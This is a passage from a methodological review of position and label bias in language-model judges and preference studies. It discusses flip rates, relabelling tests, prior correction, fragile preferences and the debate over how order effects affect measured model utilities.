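The studies disagree partly because they measure bias differently. In Norman and colleagues' study, the average flip rate on MT-Bench was 9.9%, and the average test–retest reliability implies that identical runs disagreed on about 3 or 4% of pairs. The excess is 6 or 7 points, close to the upper end of what Lukassen and colleagues found for their 2026 judges. So the studies' data differ less than their summaries, even though one reports widespread bias and the other finds it almost gone. Lukassen and colleagues also call a judge biased only if the whole 95% interval for the excess is above 5 points, so a finding of "no bias"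 doesn't rule out a small effect.

Norman and colleagues' bias figures should be read with more caution than their flip rates. For nine of the 17 judges with both measures, the reported bias is more than half the flip rate, which would be impossible if each judge had always picked a winner and both measures covered the same pairs. Ties could explain this. If a judge with no position bias calls 20% of pairs a tie and splits the rest evenly, the first answer wins 40% of the time and the formula gives a bias of 0.10. The figures may therefore partly measure how often each judge declares a tie.

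Judges flip more often when the two answers are close in quality. In Norman and colleagues' study, the median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder JudgeBench, and it rose most for judges that struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o mini, with 68% accuracy, went from 12.7% to 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were right about 96% of the time, flipped less often than they had on MT-Bench. The flip rate depends on how easily the particular judge can tell the answers apart, not only on how far apart they are for a human expert.

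In a study of 15 judges, Shi and colleagues also found that judges flipped more often when the quality gap between the answers was smaller. However, they calculated the gap from the judges' own verdicts and counted flips as ties, so a high flip rate pulls an answer's win rate towards 50% and makes the gap look small. Part of the correlation therefore comes from how they measured the gap.

Larger models tend to do better, as the PaLM 2 results suggest, but there are many exceptions. GPT-5.4 mini had a lower reported bias than GPT-5.4, though it flipped slightly more often. In the rubric study, the larger GPT-OSS model was much less biased than the smaller one, but the larger Gemma model was more biased than its smaller version. Size may help mainly by making a judge better at telling answers apart.

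A more promising reason for the low bias in Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 judges is that they wrote a brief explanation before giving a verdict, while the typed decision models did not. Two of the decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, were built from Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the judges. Both counted as biased and Qwen did not. However, Perplexity Decider's effect was fairly small, and the models also differ in their training and in how the verdict is read. The 2024 judges wrote explanations too and were still strongly biased, so an explanation is not enough by itself.

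Allowing ties doesn't explain the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 could call a tie and still chose the second summary almost every time, while Lukassen and colleagues asked for a winner and found little bias in the newest judges. Allowing ties might be expected to reduce bias, because an undecided judge can call a tie instead of picking a position.

Haiku 4.5 is the most useful case because several studies tested it. In the fifteen-judge study described earlier, it picked the first of two equally good answers an estimated 51% of the time. Norman and colleagues found a 12.3% flip rate on MT-Bench. When it compared news summaries, its estimated chance of picking the first of two equally good ones was about 1%.

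Neither the size nor the age of the model can explain such a range, so the cause must lie in the task or the prompt. The one-letter reply is a likely cause, perhaps combined with summaries that were hard to tell apart. Asking Haiku to explain its choice before giving it, on the same pairs, would show how much the reply format matters. Without that test, a low bias on one task is weak evidence that the same judge will be unbiased on another.

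### Predicting flips from one order

A judge's probabilities in one order can show which verdicts are likely to flip when the answers are swapped. Denney and DiGiuseppe grouped JEV's interest-rate comparisons by the probability it gave to its chosen answer. That probability can be below 0.5, presumably because JEV could also declare a tie.

| Probability of the chosen answer | Pairs | Flip rate |
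|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5,537 | 37% |
| 0.50–0.70 | 2,984 | 11% |
| 0.70–0.85 | 2,881 | 1.4% |
| 0.85–0.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% |
| Above 0.95 | 12,103 | 0% |

The least certain fifth of the pairs produced 84% of the flips. A tester who swapped only the pairs with certainty below 0.85 would have rerun 42% of all pairs and found all but about one of the roughly 2,400 flips.

Lukassen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their eight decision models, although they combined swaps with other irrelevant changes, such as a note about which answer most people prefer. Across most of their tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9.

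As in the earlier example of items X and Y, a modest position effect changes the winner only when the two answers are nearly equal. So many of JEV's flips probably reflect weak preferences rather than contradictory ones.

When position bias is strong, a judge's confidence is a poor guide to whether its choice will change when the order is swapped. A judge as biased as Claude Haiku 4.5 was on the news summaries would give the second of two equal summaries a probability of about 99% in either order, so its choice would change with the order. Some judges' probabilities are also too extreme to be useful. When GPT-6 Luna compared the ideologies of political parties, 74% of its probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 18% of JEV's. A tester therefore has to swap a sample of confident pairs too before using confidence to choose which of the remaining pairs to check.

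## Changing the labels and keeping the order

The first item in a prompt is usually also labelled "A" or "1", so an ordinary swap test changes each item's label and position together. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, ran such a test on five models. Each answer appeared once in first place as "Option 1" and once in second place as "Option 2". They found almost no bias when the prompt included a passage containing the right answer, and much more when the model had little basis for choosing. They say this challenges an earlier study's conclusion that models mainly favour certain labels. But a model that chose the label "1" whenever it was unsure would have given the same results.

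Moving the labels makes it easy to tell position bias from identifier bias. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, asked models to pick one of four meaningless labels (ZK, MP, RV and QT) and varied the order in which they appeared. Cohere's Command picked RV in 47 of 48 usable replies, regardless of its position. Grok 3 picked the first label all 50 times. If RV had always come first, the two models would have given nearly identical answers.

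### Ways to change the labels

Suppose a prompt lists four projects, normally labelled A to D from the top. A relabelling test can change the labels in several ways:

| Method | Labels from top to bottom | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the labels | D, C, B, A | The sequence runs backwards, and a bias that A and D share stays hidden |
| Rotate the labels over four prompts | A, B, C, D, then B, C, D, A, and so on | The sequence is unusual in three of the four prompts |
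| Assign labels at random | for example C, A, D, B | The sequence is unusual, and label effects cancel only over many prompts |
| Use labels with no natural order | for example RV, ZK, QT, MP | The model may still favour some of the labels |
| Remove the labels | none | The model has to answer in a different format, and the items' wording may matter more |

None of these methods removes position bias, because the projects stay in the same order. Reversing the labels has the same limitation as reversing a list. Rotating the labels avoids it because every project gets every letter once.

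Even labels without a natural order need to be swapped between options. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) repeats its experiments on short-term and long-term choices with seven pairs of labels, including (A)/(B), (1)/(2), (X)/(Y) and a dot and a square. An effect that appears with all seven is unlikely to come from a bias toward the letter A. But A, 1 and X each come before the other label in their pair, so a general bias toward the earlier label would persist across most of the pairs unless the tester also swaps the labels within each one.

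Without labels, the model has to answer by repeating the item's text. This rules out a preference for a letter, but a short or familiar phrase may be easier to produce than a long one. Removing labels can also lower accuracy. *Hearing the Order* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) tested four models that accept audio on written and spoken versions of the same questions, with and without the letters A to D. Accuracy was lower without the letters in all eight comparisons, by as much as 16.6 percentage points. Relative to the correct answers, the models' answers became more evenly spread over the four places in three comparisons and less evenly spread in five. The letters can't have caused the unevenness that remained after they were removed.

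### The 2023 multiple-choice study

Labruna and colleagues challenge an earlier study, *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), in which Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models of the GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 generation on three sets of multiple-choice questions. This is a different Zheng from the one who wrote the MT-Bench paper.

The first experiment put the correct answer at the same letter in every question. Llama-30B normally got 53.1% of the MMLU questions right. Its accuracy rose to 68.2% when the answer was always A and fell to 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 did best with C (74.2%) and worst with D (60.9%). Moving the answer changed both its letter and its position, so these results don't separate the two effects.

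The team then separated the effect of the letters from the effect of the order in two ways. In one run, they shuffled the letters and left the options in order. In another, they removed the letters and had GPT-3.5 write out the option it chose. To measure bias, they calculated the model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four accuracies. A model with no bias should score close to zero. ARC, in the table below, is a set of science questions.

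| Labels shown to GPT-3.5 | Bias, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | Bias, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 65.8% | 2.1 | 82.3% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| No letters | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

Shuffling the letters meant that each one could appear anywhere in the list, so position could no longer explain why the model did better with some letters than others. The bias was almost unchanged after shuffling, but it nearly disappeared when the letters were removed. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the main cause was "token bias", meaning that a model gives some letters a higher probability before it considers the options. They also found position bias, but it varied irregularly between models and tasks.

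This is good evidence about GPT-3.5 but weaker evidence about some of the open models. Removing the letters left a pronounced bias in Llama-30B and Falcon-40B, and slightly increased it in Llama-2-70B on two of the three question sets. For the open models, the team also compared how likely each model was to produce the text of each option, adjusted for length, instead of having it write out an answer. That is a different task from choosing a letter, so some of the change could come from the new format.

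*Look at the Text* (2024) raises the related objection that this research judged models by the first token of their answers. It compares these first-token answers with the answers models write out, and its subtitle describes instruction-tuned models as "more robust multiple choice selectors than you think".

### Estimating a model's preference for a letter

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction, PriDe. Like Du and Liu's model, it splits the probability of a letter into two factors:

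P(letter) ∝ prior for the letter × belief in the option beside it

The tester keeps the letters in order and rotates the options, so each option appears beside each letter once. The tester then averages each letter's log probability over the rotations. The options contribute the same amount to every letter's average, so any difference between the averages comes from the prior.

Suppose a model has to choose between a bike lane and a night bus:

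| Prompt | P(A) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|
| A: bike lane, B: night bus | 60% | 40% |
| A: night bus, B: bike lane | 96% | 4% |

The model picks A both times. Averaging the logarithms gives the same result as taking the square root of the product, which is √(0.60 × 0.96) = 0.759 for A and √(0.40 × 0.04) = 0.126 for B. Rescaled to add up to 1, these values give a prior of 0.857 for A and 0.143 for B, or 6 to 1.

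The tester then divides the model's probabilities by the prior. In the first prompt, this gives 0.60/0.857 = 0.70 for the bike lane and 0.40/0.143 = 2.80 for the night bus, which rescale to 20% and 80%. The second prompt gives the same answer. The model favours the night bus, but its bias towards A hid this in the first prompt.

The method saves prompts because the tester can estimate the prior on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and apply the average to the rest. If the model gives A 75% on a new pair, prompted only once, the same correction reduces A to 33%, and B wins. This relies on the prior being similar across questions.

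The 6-to-1 advantage may have little to do with the letter, though. A was also first in both prompts, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their prior includes position bias. One more prompt could separate the two. Suppose the tester lists the bike lane first but labels it B, labels the night bus A, and finds that the bike lane's probability drops from 60% to 27%. Its odds have fallen from 1.5 to 0.375, a factor of 4. The new labels took A's advantage away from the bike lane and gave it to the night bus, so the factor of 4 counts that advantage twice. The letter A is therefore worth √4, or 2 to 1, and being first accounts for the other 3 to 1. (This assumes that the two advantages simply multiply.)

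### Reversing a scale from 1 to 5

The number in "project #7" is arbitrary, so the project could just as well be #18. On a scale from 1 to 5, each number stands for a particular answer. A tester can still reverse the scale, but the model must then follow a new rule that may go against a familiar convention.

*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* tests whether ten models classify sentences differently when the meanings of the number labels are reversed. Each model sorted 200 sentences from film reviews into five classes. In one run, 1 meant "very negative" and 5 meant "very positive". In the other, the researchers reversed the meanings and changed the labels on the 25 worked examples to match. They then translated the numbers back into classes and counted how many sentences had changed class. They also repeated one prompt unchanged, but only at temperature 0.7.

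| Model | Reversed scale, temperature 0 | Reversed scale, temperature 0.7 | Same prompt repeated, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 13.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5% | 14.5% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.0% | 15.5% | 13.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0% | 16.5% | 5.0% |
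| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 21.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19.5% | 18.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5% | 18.5% | 6.0% |

The researchers attribute every change at temperature 0 to the prompt, but replies can vary at that setting too, and they didn't repeat the same prompt to measure how much. At temperature 0.7, reversing the scale changed significantly more answers than repeating the prompt in six of the ten models. The exceptions were Grok, Qwen and the two DeepSeek models. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, chance could explain nearly all the changes.

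Even in the other six models, something other than the numbers may be the cause. In the printed prompts, the list of classes was reversed too, so "very positive" moved from last place to first as its number changed from 5 to 1. Keeping the classes in order and counting down, from "5: very negative" to "1: very positive", would have tested the numbers alone. A model might also apply the usual scale instead of the new one and give a glowing review a 5, which would be a mistake about the scale rather than a preference for the token "5".

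Further tests on the small open model Qwen3-8B, averaged over five datasets, fit this explanation. The share of changed answers rose by 3.3 percentage points with letters instead of numbers, by 0.5 with identifiers such as "Option_1", and by 0.7 with PriDe. If many of the changes come from misreading the reversed scale, correcting for a favourite number can't be expected to prevent them.

### Labels and numbers that stand for nothing

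When the options have no content, any consistent preference has to come from the labels or their positions. Satla and Nagaraj tested 59 versions of language models this way, sending 50 requests for each combination of model, task and set of four labels. The choices were significantly uneven in 743 of the 1,053 combinations with enough usable replies. The share was 55% for arbitrary codes such as ZK, 79% for labels that suggest an order, such as A1, and 78% for familiar words. The result for familiar words is harder to interpret, because a model may avoid an option called "risky" because of the word's meaning.

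On average, the most popular label received 54% of the choices, compared with 25% under an even split. The preferences may still have been weak, because the requests specified temperature 0, at which even a tiny advantage can decide every reply. Models chose the first option more often than expected in 266 of 711 combinations and less often in 211.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, measured the strength of such preferences directly by calculating the probability of every whole number a model could give when asked for a random one. In 15 open models with usable versions from before and after instruction tuning (the training that teaches a model to follow requests), the tuned version always spread its probability less evenly. With a range of 1 to 30, making the choices even would require moving about 13% of the probability in the original Gemma 3 4B and 97% in the tuned version, which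 put nearly all its probability on 17.

Tuned models almost never chose either end of the range, and they avoided multiples of 10. Most chose 7 when the range was 1 to 10, but they shared no favourite in the larger ranges. A model's favourite number can be easy to change. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3-4B for numbers between 1 and 40. Switching off a single neuron raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77%.

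If these habits carried over to a list of 24 numbered projects, #7 and #17 might gain votes, and #1, #10, #20 and #24 might lose them. Reversing the IDs would only partly reveal this, because it swaps #1 with #24, and an equal penalty on both would go unnoticed.

These habits may not carry over to labels that stand for something. For 17 model versions, Satla and Nagaraj compared how unevenly each chose between meaningless labels with how often relabelling changed its answers to real questions. The association was only 0.04, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.33, so a model's preference among meaningless labels is a poor guide to how relabelling will affect its answers.

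### Relabelling real questions and ranked lists

The real questions in that comparison came from an experiment by Satla and Nagaraj, who gave 41 model versions 60 reasoning questions in four forms: the original, an exact repeat, a version that shifted the labels by one place but kept the options in order, and a version that moved the last option to the front but kept each option's label. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often answers changed in the altered versions than in the exact repeat.

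| Models | Labels shifted | Options reordered |
|---|---|---|
| 18 versions at temperature 0 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| 10 more versions at temperature 0 | 11.8 | 16.6 |
| 13 versions with no temperature set | 0.7 | 0.6 |

In the first two groups, changing the labels had a somewhat smaller effect than changing the order, but not a negligible one. The third group was almost unaffected, but its models and settings were both different, so the cause is unclear.

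Some of these changes would not have shown up in accuracy alone. On the 50 questions with objective answers, GPT-4o got 39 right before relabelling and 39 right after, but 11 of its answers changed. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Repeating the original prompt changed four answers.

Listwise ranking has had much less testing of this kind. Na, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-view-guided Passage Reranking with Large Language Models*, reversed and shuffled the IDs of search results while keeping the passages in order. In a separate run, they reversed the order of the passages. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well each model placed relevant passages in its top ten, averaged over three sets of queries.

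| Model | Original | IDs reversed | IDs shuffled | Passages reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankZephyr | 65.5 | 60.1 | 61.8 | 65.1 |
| FIRST | 65.3 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 59.4 |
| PE-Rank | 62.8 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 57.7 |
| ListT5 | 62.8 | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.5 |

RankZephyr was much more sensitive to the IDs than to the order, while FIRST and PE-Rank were more sensitive to the order. When the team reversed the passages, it kept the IDs "fixed", which probably means that they still counted up from the top. If so, RankZephyr performed well when every passage had a new position and a new ID, and badly only when the IDs were out of sequence. The problem looks more like difficulty matching passages to IDs in an unusual order than a bias toward particular numbers. RankZephyr's training included shuffled passages, which may explain why reversing them did so little harm. A similar difficulty matching items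 to IDs could explain GPT-4's trouble with reversed project IDs in Zurich.

These rerankers date from 2023 and 2024, and the scores measure search quality rather than agreement between rankings. Tests that reverse or shuffle item IDs in listwise prompts are hard to find for models released in 2025 or 2026. Little is known yet about how much item numbers affect those models' rankings, especially when the items have no correct order.

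## Order effects when the model is asked what it prefers

If a model acting as a judge changes its verdict when the answers are swapped, a tester with an answer key can tell which verdict was wrong. Questions about preference, such as which colour suits a child's bedroom or whether a car is better than $3,000, have no answer key. If a model picks the first option in both orders, the tester knows that position decided the answer, but not which option the model would otherwise have chosen.

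When a model's choice changes with the order of the options, the model may have no preference and let position break the tie, or it may prefer one option but have position override that preference. In the sum used earlier, the gap between the two content scores is zero in the first case. In the second, it is above zero but smaller than the advantage of the favoured position. The first case does little harm to a preference study, since there was no preference to misreport. The second is worse, because a single answer can be the opposite of what the model prefers.

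### Looking for a preference behind a flip

At temperature 0, a model that always picks the first option may have no preference, or it may have one too weak to overcome its position bias. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, separate these cases by asking again at temperature 1. In their example, a model compares options worth 5 and 5.1 and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first, so at temperature 0 it always picks the first. With uniform random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction added to the first option's score, the better option wins 87.5% of the time when it is first and 37.5% when it is second. Its overall rate is 62.5%, compared with the 50% expected if the model had no preference.

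The team sorts preferences into three kinds:

| Kind | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1, both orders combined |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | same option in both orders | that option wins more than half the time |
| Fragile | same position in both orders | one option wins more than half the time |
| Indifferent | same position in both orders | each option wins half the time |

The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose the best colour for a child's room. In a second task, the models chose the stronger of two job candidates from résumés that GPT-4o mini had written for four professions. Both tasks had four levels of quality, from "Ideal" (such as sky blue) to "Harsh" (such as black) for colours and from "Best" to "Weak" for résumés. Within each level, the researchers picked pairs in which neither option won consistently. The results therefore apply to near-ties and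 don't measure how often position decides an ordinary choice.

At temperature 0, every model chose the same position at least 98% of the time on every colour pair. The team then ran 600 comparisons per pair at temperature 1, half in each order. The table shows the percentage of these comparisons won by the more popular option. An asterisk marks results that the team counts as significant.

| Model and task | Highest quality | Second | Third | Lowest |
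|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, colours | 53 | 56* | 55* | 56* |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 54* | 51 | 64* | 61* |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 53 | 54* | 52 | 65* |
| GPT-4o mini, résumés | 50 | 57* | 57* | 51 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 51 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 57* | 52 | 66* | 54* |

Thirteen of the 24 pairs are marked significant with an asterisk. That standard is somewhat lenient, because the p-values for colours match a one-sided test and there is no correction for running 24 tests. Seven pairs remain significant under a two-sided test with a strict correction, so position was hiding a preference in at least those seven.

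Claude 3 Haiku showed a clear order effect when choosing between Pale Linen and Oyster. It picked Pale Linen 64% of the time overall, and in the 100 comparisons for which the team reports positions, it picked the first colour 20% of the time. If that rate held for all 600 comparisons, the model picked Pale Linen about 34% of the time when that colour came first and 94% when it came second. Averaging the log-odds, as in the Bradley–Terry example, gives a 74% preference for Pale Linen with the effect of position removed. Yet at temperature 0 the model almost always named whichever colour came second, even when that was Oyster.

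The pairs without an asterisk are harder to interpret. An option's overall share can differ from 50% by at most the share of answers that go to the less favoured position. On the two weakest levels of résumés, Claude 3 Haiku picked the first candidate only 1% and 0% of the time, even at temperature 1. Its overall split would therefore be close to 50–50 even if it preferred one of the résumés, so the split doesn't show that it was indifferent. A higher temperature might help reveal a preference, and so would the model's token probabilities.

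Very large samples also cause a problem, because even a 50.1% preference becomes statistically significant and counts as "fragile" rather than "indifferent". The size of the preference is more informative than which category it falls into.

### Good options first, poor options later

The favoured position also depended on how good the options were. These are the percentages of choices that went to the first of two options at temperature 1, including a check of the colour results on the larger Claude 4 Sonnet:

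| Model and task | Highest quality | Second | Third | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, colours | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, colours | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini, résumés | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |

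In every row, the bias shifts from the first option to the second as quality falls. The colour results use one pair per model and quality level, and the colours differ between models, so the choice of colours may affect the results as much as their quality does. The résumé results are more convincing because they cover four professions.

A test that mixed good and bad options could miss most of this order bias. Llama 3 8B strongly favoured the first résumé in the top two quality levels and the second in the bottom two. Averaged over all four levels, it picked the first résumé 43% of the time, which looks like a mild recency effect.

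Yin and colleagues suggest that the models compare each option with an implicit baseline from their training data, which would inflate good options and penalise poor ones. The pattern also resembles Ho and Imai's explanation for ballots, in which voters take the first acceptable name, so a later option wins only if the first is not good enough. This is only an analogy, and neither account explains the results with three options.

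### The middle of three

With three options, the models again favoured the first place when the options were good and a later place, often the middle, when they were poorer. GPT-4o mini chose the middle résumé 86%, 92% and 82% of the time at the three lowest quality levels. When choosing among "Plain" colours at temperature 0, it chose the middle one every time. Claude 3 Haiku chose the middle of three "Harsh" colours 69% of the time at temperature 1. Llama 3 8B instead avoided the middle among "Fair" colours, choosing the first, second and third places 40%, 10% and 49% of the time.

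The team calls the preference for the middle option a centrality bias and says it has no known human counterpart. But the middle of three options is also the second, and GPT-4o mini favoured the second of two résumés at the same three quality levels, so it may favour whichever option comes second. Testing with five options would separate the two explanations, since the middle option would then be third. A reversal test would miss a true preference for the middle, because reversing the order leaves the middle option in place.

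### The candidate's name

In the résumé task the model answered with a candidate's name, so the name worked as a label. The team used 30 common American names chosen to avoid racial and ethnic signals. In 960 choices among three candidates, an even split would give each name 32 wins. Claude 3 Haiku picked Christopher Taylor 62 times and Nicole Harris 8 times. In a more controlled pairwise test that swapped the résumés between the names, the model picked Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 trials.

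GPT-4o mini's wins were spread almost evenly across names, which the team takes as a sign of minimal name bias, but the model's strong position bias explains the result at least as well. Every set of three candidates appeared in all six orders, so a model that always chose the middle candidate would pick each name exactly 32 times, even if it would favor some names in the absence of position bias. GPT-4o mini's counts were more even than chance would normally produce. In paired comparisons, the team did find a small name effect among male candidates.

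Position also outweighed gender. When a man and a woman competed, GPT-4o mini chose the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time.

### Newer models and questions of taste

Most of those models date from 2024. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on pairs of first names, numbers and invented city names, in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question. The table shows how often the models chose the first option.

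| Model | First names | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 57% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini | 51% | 48% |

GPT-5 mini showed almost no position bias here, but when choosing between cities it picked the first only 39% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the first of two names, though it favoured the second when judging news summaries. The figures near 50% don't rule out position effects, since opposite biases can cancel out.

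Content still affected choices where position had a strong effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the larger of two numbers in 79% of comparisons, and in 65% of comparisons between names it chose the one more common among babies born in 2020.

### The dispute over *Utility Engineering*

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure what models prefer. The team gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model had to reply "A" or "B". The team presented each pair in both orders, generally running each prompt ten times at temperature 1, and combined the answers into one probability per pair.

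They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They found that larger models' choices fitted such utilities better, and concluded that models have coherent values of their own.

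Critics on social media pointed out that for some pairs the order of the options determined the answer more than the outcomes did. To them, this suggested that the preferences were weak at best and that the study was partly measuring a habit of answering. An order effect pushes the answer the same way every time, and looks random only after the two orders are combined. The Thurstonian model treats variance as random, so one defence of the study, that order is just another source of the variance the model already allows for, is not quite right.

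Mazeika and colleagues replied in an appendix. They agree that even leading models show order effects, though larger models show them less often. On pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o often picked "A" in both orders and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". They believe a model expresses indifference this way when it has to choose, and that averaging over both orders correctly turns it into a 50–50 preference.

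Their first piece of evidence is that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices. But the Thurstonian model has no term for position, so removing a position effect should improve the fit whether the effect was breaking ties or overriding preferences.

When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it picked whichever option was labeled "A". It consistently picked the money when the amount was $10,000, and the car when the amount was $1,000. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o was indifferent between $3,000 and the car.

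These answers show that GPT-4o responds to the amount, which counts against the strongest version of the criticism. But a preference distorted by a bias toward option A would also produce them. Suppose a model values the car at $4,000, and being option A makes any offer as attractive as one worth 65% more. If the choice is between the car and $3,000, the model picks whichever is option A, even though it prefers the car, because the money counts as $4,950 when listed as A and the car counts as $6,600 when listed as A. In either order, the model takes the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, as GPT-4o did.

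In this example, the model would pick "A" in both orders for any amount between about $2,400 and $6,600. Sampling at temperature 1 within such a range could help distinguish the two readings. If the model is indifferent throughout the range, it should choose the money about half the time at every amount, averaged over both orders. If position is overriding a preference, that average should rise with the amount.

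It is also unclear whether GPT-4o favoured the first option or the letter A, because the first option was always labelled A. The team tried other labels, including Red and Blue, 1 and 2, and X and Y, and the fitted utilities correlated strongly across them. This shows that the utilities are robust to the choice of labels, but it can't show how much a label influences a single answer, because averaging over both orders cancels any constant advantage a label had.

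Order effects do not make the utilities meaningless. Most pairs drawn from 500 varied outcomes are probably far apart in utility, and a position advantage that is the same for every pair does not move the point at which two outcomes are equally preferred. But *Fragile Preferences* shows that a model can follow position and still have a preference, so picking "A" in both orders isn't reliable evidence of indifference. The error matters most where an argument depends on small differences in utility.

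### Allowing the model to have no preference

A more direct way to test for indifference is to offer the model a neutral answer. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) did this in *Randomness, Not Representation* to test a widely discussed claim from *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of 11 countries, in both directions. Some countries scored higher than others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included that option.

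This supports the idea that forced choices can make indifference look like preference, but it doesn't show that order was responsible. Khan and colleagues also averaged over both directions, so a model that only followed position would have given every country the same score. The differences on the four-point scale must have another cause. They may be due to chance, since the team ran only three trials, or to a slight preference that shows only when the model has to choose.

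The neutral answer may not be the true one either, because training may have taught GPT-4o to answer "No preference" to questions about nationality. The two studies also measured different things. Khan and colleagues note that their own study averaged ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues calculated how many lives in one country the model would trade for a life in another.

Models often choose a neutral option when one is offered. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when asked what they preferred, and they did so in 48% to 100% of cases. A model that answers "Depends" could still have a firm preference in each specific situation, so that answer is not the same as indifference.

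A tester could check the appendix's explanation by offering a neutral answer on two groups of pairs, those where the model follows position and those where it picks the same option in both orders. If picking "A" in both orders expresses indifference, the model should choose the neutral answer much more often on the first group.

### What averaging hides

Combining both orders into one figure remains common. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran each comparison ten times in each order, at temperature 0, and pooled the answers into a single win rate. Utilities fitted to pairwise choices also still predict well, with 94.4% accuracy on held-out choices across seven newer models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). But very different behaviour can produce the same average. Here are four imaginary models choosing between X and Y:

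| Model | Picks X when X is first | Picks X when X is second | Average | Preference for X with position removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 100% | 0% | 50% | unknown |
| L | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| M | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| N | 99% | 21% | 60% | 84% |

K's answer depends entirely on the order, while L's is random in either order, but both choose X 50% of the time across the two orders. Someone who asks K only with X first will get X every time and may mistake this for a firm preference. L shows no preference between X and Y, but K might have one that is too small to overcome its position bias, and more runs of the same two prompts would not reveal it.

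M and N also have the same average, although N prefers X much more strongly. The last column averages the log-odds from the two orders. Averaging percentages understates a preference when position bias is strong, so a comparison between two averages can reflect a difference in position bias rather than in preference.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses data on whether models favour text written by language models, especially their own. In these data, position bias made Llama 3.1 70B appear to disfavour its own product descriptions. The model chose them 63% of the time, 19.5 percentage points less often than it chose other models' descriptions, but position decided 72% of the choices involving its own text and only 26% of the others. Among the items where it made the same choice in both orders, it chose its own text 83% of the time, only 1.9 points more often than it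 chose other models' text.

The study sets a good example by reporting three figures for each comparison: the raw share, the share among items decided the same way in both orders, and the share of items decided by position. The second figure should be reported with the third because it leaves out the close calls and may describe only a small part of the data.

The most useful addition to a preference study is a separate percentage for each order, with the number of runs behind it. Readers can then calculate the average and the size of the position effect, and can tell K from L. They also need to know how many pairs flipped in each direction, how often the answer changed when the tester repeated the same prompt, and whether the model had to choose.

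Ten runs in each order are enough to distinguish K from L, but not L from a model with a slight preference. With 20 answers, the average can easily be off by 11 percentage points by chance, and most of the preferences in *Fragile Preferences* were smaller than that. The study's 600 comparisons per pair reduce the typical error to about two points.

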